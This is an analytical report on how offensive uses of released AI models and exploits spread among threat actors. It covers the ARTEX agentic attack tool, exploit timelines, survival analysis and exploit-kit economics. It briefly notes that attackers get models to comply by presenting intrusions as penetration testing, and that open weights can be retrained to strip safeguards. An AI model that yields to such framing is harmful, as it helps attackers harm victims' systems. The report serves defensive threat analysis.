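# How quickly offensive uses of a released AI model spread among threat actors

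## What spreads after an AI model is released, and how it is counted

Offensive use of an AI model means using it to attack computer systems or defraud people. Current models can write malicious code, search a network for weak points and carry out long series of commands. Some of the people who obtain them are threat actors, who range from novices with downloaded scripts to state agencies. The first threat actor to use a new model may do so within days. How long others take to follow, and how many ever do, depends largely on factors outside the model. Nearly all the evidence comes from cybersecurity, because defenders there have long kept dated records of attacks.

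A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers release models either as hosted services or with open weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers send requests over the internet, so the provider can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy from the Centre for Future Generations, adds that others can retrain such a model to get past its built-in safeguards.

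In both cases it helps to follow one fixed model, a single released version whose weights stay the same whatever tools or instructions people add around it. Misuse of a fixed model can still grow from month to month, as shown by ARTEX, a free tool that passes the steps of a break-in to AI agents. According to an FBI alert of 13 November 2026, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), its developer put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and threat actors have used it since at least August. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside one. On the attackers' copies that investigators analysed, the most common choice was the DeepSeek Flash models from China. They were cheap and capable enough, and they showed no visible guardrails when the operator presented the job as penetration testing, meaning an authorised attack to find a system's weaknesses.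 None of this required a change to DeepSeek's weights. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of AI use in the criminal underground, accordingly insist on distinguishing the tooling from the model. Much of the growth in what attackers get from a fixed model comes through scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps.

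### Four things that can spread

Access to the model usually spreads first. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model on the day it is released. Hosted models require an account, and attackers who cannot or will not open one may steal somebody else's. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, describes an Amazon investigation of groups linked to China that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the models that found more credentials.

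Knowledge of how to use the model offensively is a separate matter, and it forms part of attackers' tradecraft, or working methods. It includes which requests the model refuses, how to word them so that it complies, which tasks it does reliably and how to notice when it has gone wrong. Some of this spreads easily, such as the trick of calling an attack a penetration test, which can be explained in one sentence. Other parts take practice. Hughes and colleagues say that users typically adopt a new technology slowly and piecemeal, with much local trial and error. Drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels, they found considerable interest in generative AI but fairly little disruption to how cybercrime works. For that reason, adoption here means a threat actor's first use of a model in real offensive work, not discussion or testing.

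Ready-made tools spread by copying, and they let people work with much less knowledge of their own. They are also hard to withdraw. ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October 2026, but modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition remained. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were offering it for download. The company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that independent copies are still available. A tool can also remain usable after its operator loses access to a model. ARTEX, for example, works with Claude, GPT, Kimi and several others.

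Finally, successful attacks can spread, and their number need not follow the number of attackers, because one well-placed intrusion can lead to thousands of attempts without any new attackers. The FBI lists a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another case, a compromise affecting customers of one backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 downstream organisations' accounts.

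### Three measures of spread

First-use lag is the time from a model's release to its first documented offensive use. It depends on the fastest attacker and on someone noticing the use, and later users do not affect it. The lag can be uncertain when sources disagree about the release date. The FBI dates ARTEX's release to July and Greig dates it to August, so the lag before the first known misuse may have been days or several weeks. This lag is also measured from the release of ARTEX, which is a tool, rather than from the releases of the models it runs on.

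Prevalence is the number of threat actors using the model offensively at a given time, and it depends heavily on what counts as use. In September 2026, Google's threat researchers were ready to assume that all threat actors used AI in some way, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the more advanced attackers only beginning to move from simple prompting to agents, according to its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). Both statements can be true because using some AI model for something is a much lower threshold than running break-ins through an agent. Neither statement gives the prevalence of any particular model.

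Counts of installed tools have a similar problem. The FBI cites about 1,600 ARTEX control consoles visible on the public internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), summarising a report in The Hacker News, gives 8,427 for the period from 1 June to 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool. The larger figure counts every console seen over nearly six months, rather than those visible at one time. Both figures include consoles run by researchers and security teams who were only testing the tool, and both miss consoles behind firewalls. They are decent evidence that copying continued after the tool was withdrawn, but a poor measure of how many attackers there were.

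The third measure is the number of attacks per month, or the harm they cause. It matters most to victims and is the hardest to attribute to a model. Firms that help organisations after a break-in told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. That rise includes breaches that did not involve AI. Timing is also weak evidence that a tool caused an incident. The FBI published its alert during a run of outages at American banks, airports and online services, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting the outages to the tool.

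A hypothetical timeline shows how far the three measures can diverge. Suppose 2,000 threat actors are active worldwide and a developer releases a model on 1 March. On 5 March, a skilled group uses it to break into a company.

| Month after release | What has happened | Threat actors using the model | Successful attacks that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One skilled group has started | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A few others have worked out similar methods | 5 | 10 |
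| 6 | A written guide is going round the forums | 12 | 24 |
| 12 | A free tool built on the model is available | 40 | 320 |

The first-use lag is four days. A year later, prevalence is 2%, or 40 of 2,000 threat actors. Monthly attacks have meanwhile risen from 2 to 320, because there are more users and the tool has raised each user's output from two attacks a month to eight. Someone might suppose from the lag alone that the whole underground had the model within a week, or dismiss the model because of the prevalence alone.

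### Who the threat actors are

State groups have money, trained staff and time for research. Hughes and colleagues expect new techniques to come from well-resourced groups like these, academic laboratories and security companies far more often than from the criminal underground. State groups are more likely to be limited by their skilled operators' working hours and the consequences of being exposed. The risk of exposure should make them wary of hosted models, whose providers keep logs, but it does not always. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis by the AI developer Anthropic, describes an espionage group that ran much of a campaign through Anthropic's own hosted model, Claude. State groups also use free tools, as other threat actors do. Microsoft has seen prominent state-backed Chinese groups using ARTEX.

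Breaking into systems is only one part of how organised criminals earn money. Hughes and colleagues argue that many criminal businesses struggle to grow because of dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen goods into usable money, all under pressure from the police. A gang that already has more stolen data than it can sell therefore gains little from a model that finds flaws faster.

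Some criminals sell services to other criminals. They rent out networks of infected machines, sell access to systems they have already broken into, or provide a tool and help running it. They have little capacity for original research, and they compete with one another for customers, servers and infected machines. These sellers affect how quickly offensive uses spread because when one of them adopts a model, all of that seller's customers benefit without having to learn anything about it.

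In the forum evidence so far, low-skilled users gained little from AI coding assistants compared with the ready-made scripts they already had, even though novices might be expected to benefit most from AI. They also valued the forums' company and status as much as the instruction. The FBI, however, warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions against many targets at once. The two findings may be compatible, since ARTEX is itself a ready-made tool and the forum study is largely about chatbots and coding assistants. But the FBI's warning concerns what the tool makes possible, and it is still unclear how many novices have adopted it.

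### Flaws, patches and exploits

Much of what is known about the speed of spread comes from older work on how attackers exploit software flaws. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the system's owner has not allowed. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of it. Each publicly known flaw receives a unique label called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. A patch is the software maker's correction, and it protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before any patch exists. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a summary of work by Google's threat researchers, reports the first time they saw a criminal use a zero-day exploit that they believe AI helped to develop.

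The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in a real attack, and there is a clear remedy. A failed attempt counts as exploitation, even against a decoy machine. Scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof of concept (code that demonstrates how an exploit would work) does not. The definition of adoption given above separates use from talk in much the same way.

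Records of this kind already show speed and rarity side by side. In CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order to federal agencies, the agency stated that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. Of the flaws they did use, they were exploiting 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. Put together, the figures mean that attackers hit fewer than 2 in every 100 known flaws on the first day. The 4% is a share of flaws, though, and does not reveal how many attackers used each one. (CISA replaced the order in June 2026, and under the new one, which Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, describes, known exploitation is one of four factors that decide how urgently an agency must patch.)

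### How far exploits are a guide to AI misuse

Software flaws are a reasonable comparison partly because their records offer more data. There are many flaws but only a few widely misused models, and a flaw has a disclosure date and often a date of first known exploitation, which correspond to a model's release and its first offensive use. The people involved are also largely the same. In both fields, a skilled minority can act first, and others can follow once somebody has packaged the method for them. CISA states in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which covers ARTEX and similar tools, that these programs add speed and scale but change neither the techniques attackers use nor the flaws they target. If so, a good part of AI misuse consists of exploiting the flaws that the older records describe.

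The comparison with exploits is weaker after first use. An exploit works on one flaw, or a short chain of them, and loses value as owners install the patch, whereas a model can help with many kinds of attack. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the users' actions to a standard catalogue of attack methods. The users had applied AI to 482 different techniques, covering all 14 stages and aims in the catalogue, and the median user had applied it to 16. Patching one flaw blocks very little of this activity, and users keep finding new applications. The share of accounts that the analysts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain some of the rise. The sample also included only cases with enough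 detail to classify, so it may not represent all misuse.

AI misuse also has no counterpart to the list of exploited flaws. An exploit often leaves traces that identify the flaw, but a phishing message or malicious code seldom shows which model helped write it. The provider of a hosted model can search its logs. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, there may be no outside record, so the first documented use can come well after the first actual use.

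Exploit records are therefore a better guide to how soon the fastest attackers act than to how long misuse lasts or how large it becomes. Released attack tools are a closer precedent for those later stages because, like released AI models, they have many uses, remain available after the original is withdrawn, and can be improved by other people.

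## How soon attackers exploit a disclosed software flaw

When a software maker discloses a flaw, it usually publishes a patch and an advisory that names the affected versions and briefly describes the problem. Defenders need both, but attackers can read them too, and the two together often contain enough information to work out an attack.

### From advisory to attack

An attacker learns from the advisory which part of the program is faulty and what kind of mistake it contains. Comparing the patched code with the previous version then narrows the search to the lines that changed. From these, the attacker can write a first exploit, often a proof of concept that works once on their own machine. Making it reliable takes more work, because real targets run different versions and settings, and an exploit that only crashes the target gives no access. The attacker then still has to find vulnerable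 systems, deliver the exploit and use the access it provides.

ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* describes attacks in 2026 on a pair of flaws in WordPress, the website software, which became widespread less than 48 hours after the patch. The attackers first confirmed that a site was vulnerable and read its database, then tried to create an administrator account and install a web shell, a small program that takes commands over the web.

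Attackers take much longer to exploit other flaws. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, an account of research by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, contrasts two flaws from 2023. One was a faulty login check in a WordPress payments plugin, which was simple to exploit and which attackers used soon after exploit code appeared. The other was a memory error in Fortinet's FortiOS, the software on a widely used firewall. An exploit for it had to defeat several protections and handle a custom scrambling scheme. Attackers took far longer to exploit this flaw, even though publicity and exploit code came immediately.

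AI can shorten the stages that consist of reading and writing code, such as finding the important change in a patch or drafting an exploit. It also helps some attackers make their exploits more reliable. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes a group that broke into web servers around the world through publicly disclosed flaws. The group used AI to generate payloads, automate exploits, check that they worked and troubleshoot the ones that failed. It also used older free tools such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. The case shows which tasks attackers give to AI in 2026, but not how much time or money this saved them, and good figures from real attacks are scarce.

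### What the published figures measure

Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation, but several of the best-known figures use a different start or end point. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) looked for public exploit code, whether or not anyone had used it in an attack, and found it for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws. The median time to publication was 2 days, but a minority of exploits appeared so much later that the mean was 91 days.

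Tenable's *Why Early Visibility Matters* covers 63,862 flaws disclosed between January 2024 and September 2025. Of these, 2.6% had a public proof of concept and 0.5% had evidence of exploitation. For the exploited flaws, the median time from disclosure to known exploitation was 5 days and the mean was 42 days.

Rapid7, another security company, reports that the median time to a flaw's inclusion in CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 to 5 days in 2025, and the mean from 61 to 28.5 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that this is the time from the flaw's publication to its listing. The figure would therefore fall if CISA listed flaws sooner, even if attackers exploited them no faster.

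Mandiant has the most quoted series on the average time between a patch's release and the first attacks on the flaw. A negative value means that attackers started before the patch came out. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives Mandiant's average as 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year* gives 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports minus 1 day for 2024. Mandiant's own summary of its findings, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), gives an estimated mean of minus 7 days for 2025. In one 2026 case, which MacDonald followed day by day in *Field Notes*, quiet probing of a flaw in the hosting software cPanel went on for 17 days before the maker disclosed it.

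Two other projects count how often exploitation starts on or before the day a flaw is published. Both take that day from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the American government's catalogue of flaws. VulnCheck, a company whose list of exploited flaws is broader than CISA's, calculates the share of each year's new entries that it added on or before the day of NVD publication. It groups flaws by the year they joined its list, so a flaw from 2019 that joins in 2026 counts in 2026, with its seven-year delay. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* describes a method that uses both lists but groups flaws by the year in their CVE number. By that method, the share rises from 19% for flaws from 2018 to 54% for those from 2025.

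| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median (days) | Mean (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | Disclosure | Public exploit code | 2 | 91 |
| Tenable, own list | Disclosure | Known exploitation | 5 | 42 |
| Tenable, CISA's list | Disclosure | CISA listing | 10 | 50 |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Publication | CISA listing | 5 | 28.5 |
| Kutscher, 2025 | Patch | First exploitation | not given | −7 |
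| Zero Day Clock, flaws from 2025 | NVD publication | Earliest exploitation record | 0 | 21 |

### Why the figures disagree

In Tenable's two rows, the flaws come from the same 21 months, but the median doubles from 5 days to 10 when the end date comes from CISA's list. The choice of start date can matter even more, because Tenable found that flaws reached the NVD an average of 15 days after their first disclosure. If attackers exploit a flaw ten days after the maker's advisory and the NVD publishes it five days later, measuring from the NVD date puts the exploitation five days before disclosure.

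Defenders need the median to know how soon a typical exploited flaw comes under attack. The mean depends heavily on a few flaws that attackers first exploited a year or more after disclosure, and it can fall sharply when those flaws drop out of the sample.

Nearly all these figures leave out the flaws that nobody exploited. Tenable's median of 5 days covers 314 of 63,862 flaws, or about 1 in 200. Public exploit code makes exploitation more likely, but Mandiant knew of no exploitation for 72% of the 2023 flaws that had at least one public exploit or proof of concept.

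Mandiant's mean for 2023 also combines zero-days with n-days, which are flaws that attackers first exploit after a patch is available. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) counts 97 zero-days and 41 n-days for that year. Earlier averages may not have combined the two. In a study of flaws from 2018 and 2019, FireEye Mandiant found that most exploitation came before the patch or within a few days of it. That fits a mean of 63 days only if some of the remaining flaws had very long delays, or if the mean left out zero-days. Because it is unclear which is true, the series from 63 to minus 7 days can't be treated as one consistent measurement.

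Even with a consistent method, the combined mean could obscure how long attackers take after disclosure. An analysis of 2023 flaws, published in Global Security Mag, excluded zero-days and found that attackers took an average of 24.5 days from disclosure. If that figure still held, 30% of exploited flaws were n-days, and attackers exploited the zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch, the combined mean would be 0.3 × 24.5 − 0.7 × 20, or about −7 days, even though attackers took more than three weeks on average to exploit flaws that already had a patch.

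Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track zero-days for Google, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the fall in the mean did not come from a steady rise in zero-days either. The exact averages are somewhat uncertain because first-exploitation dates are often secret or vague. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, the company regards its figures as conservative for this reason.

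### Recent flaws look faster than they are

If analysts count only the flaws that attackers have already exploited, attackers seem to be speeding up even when they are not. A flaw that was disclosed last month and will first be exploited a year from now is not yet counted, so the data for recent years consist mostly of flaws that attackers exploited quickly.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten flaws are disclosed in each of two years. In both years attackers exploit nine of them, after 0, 2, 5, 20, 60, 150, 300, 500 and 700 days, and never exploit the tenth. An analyst who examines the older group several years later sees all nine delays, with a median of 60 days. The analyst examines the newer group sooner, when five of its flaws have been public for 200 days and the other five for only 40. If the first five are those with delays of 2, 20, 60, 300 and 700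 days, the analyst sees exploitation only after 0, 2, 5, 20 and 60 days. The median is then 5 days, although attackers behaved identically in both years.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects for this. It keeps each unexploited flaw in the calculation for as long as somebody has been watching it. The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

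S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all exploitation days up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of flaws still unexploited after t days, d is the number that attackers first exploit on a given day, and n is the number that were unexploited and under observation just before that day. The calculation for the newer group follows.

| Day | Unexploited flaws under observation (n) | First exploited that day (d) | Share still unexploited, S(t) |
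|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 |

Observation of three unexploited flaws ends on day 40, so they leave the calculation and only three others remain in it on day 60. The estimated share of flaws still unexploited first drops to half or below on day 60, so the median is 60 days, the same as in the older group.

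The method assumes that flaws that drop out would have been exploited at the same rate as those that stay. It also cannot estimate when a given share will be exploited if the data do not reach that share. In an example in Minitab's *Kaplan-Meier estimation method*, 13 of 50 items had not failed by the end of the test, so the program gives no time by which three quarters fail. The problem is even more severe for software flaws, because attackers never exploit the great majority of them, and so there is no median time to estimate across all disclosed flaws. It is better to compare the share exploited within a fixed period, such as 30 days, among flaws that have been public for at least that long. Householder and colleagues give a figure of this type for exploit code, which appeared within 365 days for 4.1% of flaws.

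Published trends suggest that the bias from short follow-up can be large. Feutrill, Ranathunga and colleagues reported in *The Effect of Common Vulnerability Scoring System Metrics on Vulnerability Exploit Delay* that the median time to a public exploit fell from 296 days for flaws from 2005 to 6 days for flaws from 2018. Their exploit records ended on 9 July 2018, so no flaw from that year could show a delay of much more than six months. In 2026, Zero Day Clock put the median for 2018 flaws at 771 days. It measured recorded exploitation instead of public exploit code, so longer follow-up does not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who had extended the earlier trend in 2018 would have concluded that the delay was about to vanish.

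### The Zero Day Clock's exponential trend

The Zero Day Clock website now makes a similar forecast. Zero Day Clock holds that the time from disclosure to a working exploit is collapsing exponentially, and fits this formula to its yearly medians:

TTE(year) = a · e^(−b · (year − 2018))

TTE is the median time-to-exploit in days, a is its value in 2018, and b sets how fast it falls. Under this formula, the median should shrink by the same proportion every year. The site's medians for 2018 to 2026 are 771, 485, 231, 68, 68, 5.3, 0.5, 0 and 0 days. The median fell by 37% in 2019, 52% in 2020 and 71% in 2021, did not change in 2022, and fell by more than 90% in both 2023 and 2024.

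A least-squares fit to the nine medians nevertheless looks excellent by the usual measure, accounting for about 99% of the variation. It gives a ≈ 794 and b ≈ 0.62, so the median halves about every 13 months. But most of the variation lies in the first three years, when the medians were hundreds of days. The curve fits worst in the most recent years, from which a forecast has to start. It predicts medians of 35, 19 and 10 days for 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the actual medians were 5.3, 0.5 and 0 days.

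Biases at both ends of the series also make the decline look steeper. At the site's last audit, on 11 May 2026, a flaw from January 2025 had been public for about 16 months, so its delay could not have reached 771 days. CISA's list began in November 2021, so if attackers exploited a flaw within a week of its disclosure in July 2018 but the date comes from CISA's listing, the recorded delay is about 1,200 days. Zero Day Clock uses another database to find earlier dates for these older flaws, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. One of the site's two descriptions of its method accepts a proof of concept on GitHub as the end of the delay, while the other counts only flaws with confirmed exploitation.

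Some acceleration probably remains. Counting the flaws exploited on the day of disclosure requires no long follow-up, so this count gives a fairer comparison between years than the median. Multiplying the site's shares by its yearly totals gives about 52 such flaws for 2018 and 298 for 2024, nearly six times as many. The number of disclosed flaws grew more slowly, from 14,714 in 2017, by Feutrill and colleagues' count, to roughly 36,500 a year in Tenable's period. Wider lists, better detection and the missing early dates for older flaws must account for some of the difference. *Time to next exploit* (Robinson, 2025), which relied on CISA's list alone, found 146 exploited flaws from 2023 and the same number from 2024.

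AI probably explains little of the long decline, because Zero Day Clock's median had already fallen from 771 to 68 days for flaws from 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT. Rapid7 says of 2025 that AI is shortening the time between exposure and exploitation. But Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and systemic failures. Evidence for a large AI effect would have to come from 2026, and the records for that year still cover too little time for medians to be reliable.

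### PHP2Shell

A case from October 2026 tested the fear of instant mass exploitation. PHP2Shell is the nickname of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, that can let an outsider run code on a server. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, they potentially exposed sites built on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that technical details leaked before PHP released its fixes on 21 October. By that evening, there were reports of attempted attacks, and people had posted exploit code of varying quality.

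Defenders moved fast too. That day, Stewart told customers of WordPress.com, a large host, that their sites were already safe (*Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Kerner describes mass patching worldwide (*PHP2Shell explained*, 2026).

Five days after the fix, attackers had made many attempts to exploit the flaws, but confirmed successes were rare. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab's decoy machines and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Of those addresses, 171 had moved past probing to sending code. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 working shells, which let attackers run commands, on unpatched decoys. Karimi had made those decoys easy to exploit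 by having a single server process handle all requests. No real organisation had publicly reported a successful attack. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement connecting a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws.

The main obstacle seems to have been reliability. Dan Guido, head of the security company Trail of Bits, said his company had an unpublished exploit that worked on ordinary servers under load, including servers that randomise where programs keep their data in memory. A very skilled team could therefore build such an exploit within days. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the whole industry had been spending its AI budgets on the flaws for barely a week. He firmly denied that reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was happening. Both sides clearly had access to AI help, but code that worked on some servers was still far from working on almost all of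 them.

Mass exploitation can still happen quickly, despite the PHP2Shell case. The WordPress flaws that ELLIO tracked reached that point in under 48 hours. They allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a site's database queries, and the attack worked on a default installation without having to get past memory protections. Rapid patching may have limited the damage from PHP2Shell, and five days is too short to rule out later attacks. These cases suggest that the difficulty of the particular flaw still matters a great deal, even when everyone has access to capable models.

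The time-to-exploit in this case also depends on what counts as exploitation. Under CISA's rule, which counts failed attempts, the delay was close to zero. If exploitation requires a confirmed victim, it had not yet been established by 26 October.

### From the first attacker to the rest

The n-day figures are the most relevant for estimating how soon the first threat actors will use a newly released AI model. Zero-days have no close equivalent, since outsiders normally cannot use a model before its developer gives them access, so Mandiant's figure of minus 7 days is a poor guide. In the 2023 figures without zero-days, attackers exploited 41% of the flaws within a week of disclosure and 55% within two weeks. If they had exploited the remaining flaws at the first week's rate, the two-week share would have been 1 − 0.59², or 65%. Because the rate slows after the first week, a statistical model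 of first use needs a fast early group and a long tail. These percentages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so the chance that nobody uses a given AI model at all needs a separate estimate.

Like first-use lag, time-to-exploit depends only on the first attacker, so it doesn't show how many others follow. The records normally hold one date per flaw. Delft's 600 addresses can't be counted as 600 attackers, because one person can send requests from many machines and several people can share one. Incident investigations come closer to counting attackers. In Help Net Security's account of Mandiant's 2025 cases, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more exploited it afterwards.

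## How exploit kits and released attack tools reach more attackers

Most threat actors cannot write a reliable exploit and have to buy, rent or copy one, so the number of attackers who use a flaw depends largely on what skilled developers do with their exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a collection of 23 iPhone exploits through three sets of users. In February 2025, a surveillance company's customer was using some of them against selected targets. By that summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had placed the same exploits on hacked Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China had placed them on a very large number of fake finance websites to try to steal cryptocurrency from visitors with vulnerable iPhones.

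Google does not know how the exploits changed hands but suspects an active second-hand market. The last users had the least need for secrecy or skill. In one case they left the debugging version online, which exposed every exploit and its internal code name. Apple had patched one of the main flaws in January 2024, almost two years before the exploits were most widely used.

### How an exploit kit works

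Coruna is a recent example of an exploit kit, a packaged set of exploits that customers can use without writing any themselves. In the early 2010s, criminals commonly rented such kits to infect people's computers as they browsed the web. When somebody opened a hacked page or a malicious advertisement, hidden code sent their browser to a web server running the kit. The kit checked the visitor's software and chose a suitable exploit. If the exploit worked, the server installed the malware the customer had supplied.

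*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studied the exploit trade from inside a Russian-language criminal market. Getting in took about six months of building a credible false identity. The records ran from July 2010 to April 2017 and contained 89 exploits for 57 flaws, sold in 38 packages, six of which were kits. A typical kit held seven exploits and cost about $400 to rent for two or three weeks. A standalone exploit typically cost $3,000, and the buyer still had to add malware and find a way to deliver it to victims.

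The rent also covered maintenance, with sellers adding new exploits, disguising old ones from antivirus programs, and sometimes directing web traffic to the kit to supply victims. Half the kits were still being discussed on the market after more than 500 days, compared with about 220 days for the other packages. In eWeek's *Cyber-Attackers Speeding Up Exploits of Known Software Flaws*, Kevin Haley of the security company Symantec says that once an attack becomes well known, the sellers add it to their kits, and then every buyer can use it.

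Cheaper exploits seem to spread further. Allodi checked which of the traded exploits Symantec had later detected in mass attacks. Other things being equal, doubling a package's price was associated with roughly half the odds of detection, and doubling the replies to its advertisement with roughly twice the odds. The sample was small, and Symantec had detected 66 of its 78 exploits. These results cannot establish that a lower price caused the wider use, but the pattern is what one would expect if many would-be attackers have little money.

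### How soon new exploits reached the kits

In the best-known cases, exploits spread very fast. In July 2015, intruders published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company, including an unpatched exploit for Adobe's Flash Player. Help Net Security's *Zero-day disclosure-to-weaponization period cut in half* reports that Nuclear and at least one other kit offered the exploit on 7 July, a day before Adobe's patch. Magnitude, RIG and HanJuan followed on 8, 9 and 10 July. The leaked files included clear instructions for using the exploit, which made this easier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BlackHat*. The kits' customers then used the exploit for different purposes, including stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom and advertising fraud.

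Without a leak, kit developers had to work from the patch, which took longer. In 2014, a Flash exploit reached the Angler and Fiesta kits a week after Adobe's fix. The French researcher Kafeine told Threatpost that this was "really, really fast" and that the previous best had been perhaps three weeks. *The recently Patched Flash flaw exploited by Angler EK to serve malware* (Paganini, 2015) reports a delay of about two weeks for another flaw. Once one kit had an exploit, competitors could add it quickly. SecurityWeek's *Exploit for Recently Patched Flash Flaw Added to Magnitude, Neutrino, Nuclear Pack* describes three other kits adding one within days of Angler.

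These cases made the news because they were fast. In Allodi's data, exploits first appeared in a kit a median of 294 days after the flaw was published (the mean was 372), compared with a median of 75 days for standalone exploits. Allodi suggests that kit sellers may have waited to see which standalone exploits were reliable before including them. The kit figures cover only 25 exploits and exclude six that sellers added in updates without giving a date.

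Allodi also found that the delays were shrinking by about 30% a year. Some of that fall probably reflects the start of the market, when new kits came with exploits for old flaws. Even so, the gap between one week and 294 days means that a forecast of when ordinary criminals will get an exploit would be many months too early in most cases if it were based on the fastest kit.

### Why the kits declined

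Browser exploit kits relied on a few widely installed plug-ins that people seldom updated. Recorded Future's *Gone in a Flash* found that most of the flaws kits used most often in 2015 were in Flash. According to Trend Micro, the RIG kit added six Flash exploits that year and only one for Internet Explorer. This reliance on plug-ins made sellers vulnerable to changes in browsers. Java exploits became scarce on the market Allodi studied after 2013, when browsers began to block plug-ins and a Java update tightened the default settings. Browsers later stopped running Flash automatically, and Adobe ended support for it at the end of 2020. Automatic browser updates also left fewer old versions to attack.

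Arrests also removed some of the leading sellers. In 2013, Russian police arrested the developer of Blackhole, then the most popular kit. Angler disappeared in June 2016, shortly after the arrest of a large criminal group in Russia.

Criminals kept renting tools from developers after exploit kits declined. Many switched to emails that trick people into running malware, to stolen passwords, and to access bought from other criminals. Ransomware developers adopted an arrangement similar to that of the kit sellers, supplying the software and taking a share of the ransom.

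### The attacker who avoids unnecessary work

*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) offers an economic explanation for why so many attackers kept using old exploits when new ones were for sale. It concerns mass attackers, who want to break into as many machines as possible and do not care which. Such an attacker needs only one working exploit for a given program. A second exploit for the same version costs money but gives access to few additional machines, so it is better to wait until the first is no longer profitable before buying another.

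In a simplified form of their model, the attacker switches when:

n_new · r − c > n_old(t) · r

Here n_new is the number of machines the new exploit would compromise, n_old(t) is the number still vulnerable to the old exploit after time t, r is the average revenue from each machine, and c is the cost of obtaining the new exploit. The cost of the old exploit does not appear because the attacker has already paid it. As owners update their software, n_old falls, and eventually the new exploit is worth its cost.

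In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) developed this into a full model of investment over time. They assumed owners patch at a steady rate λ, so the number of vulnerable machines shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), and that the attacker values money now more than money later, which makes a large payment up front less attractive. Using ordinary discount rates of 1% to 20%, they estimated that a new exploit would take at least about 100 to 400 days to become the better choice. Their model applies to many attackers at once because mass attackers mostly draw on the same pool of exploits.

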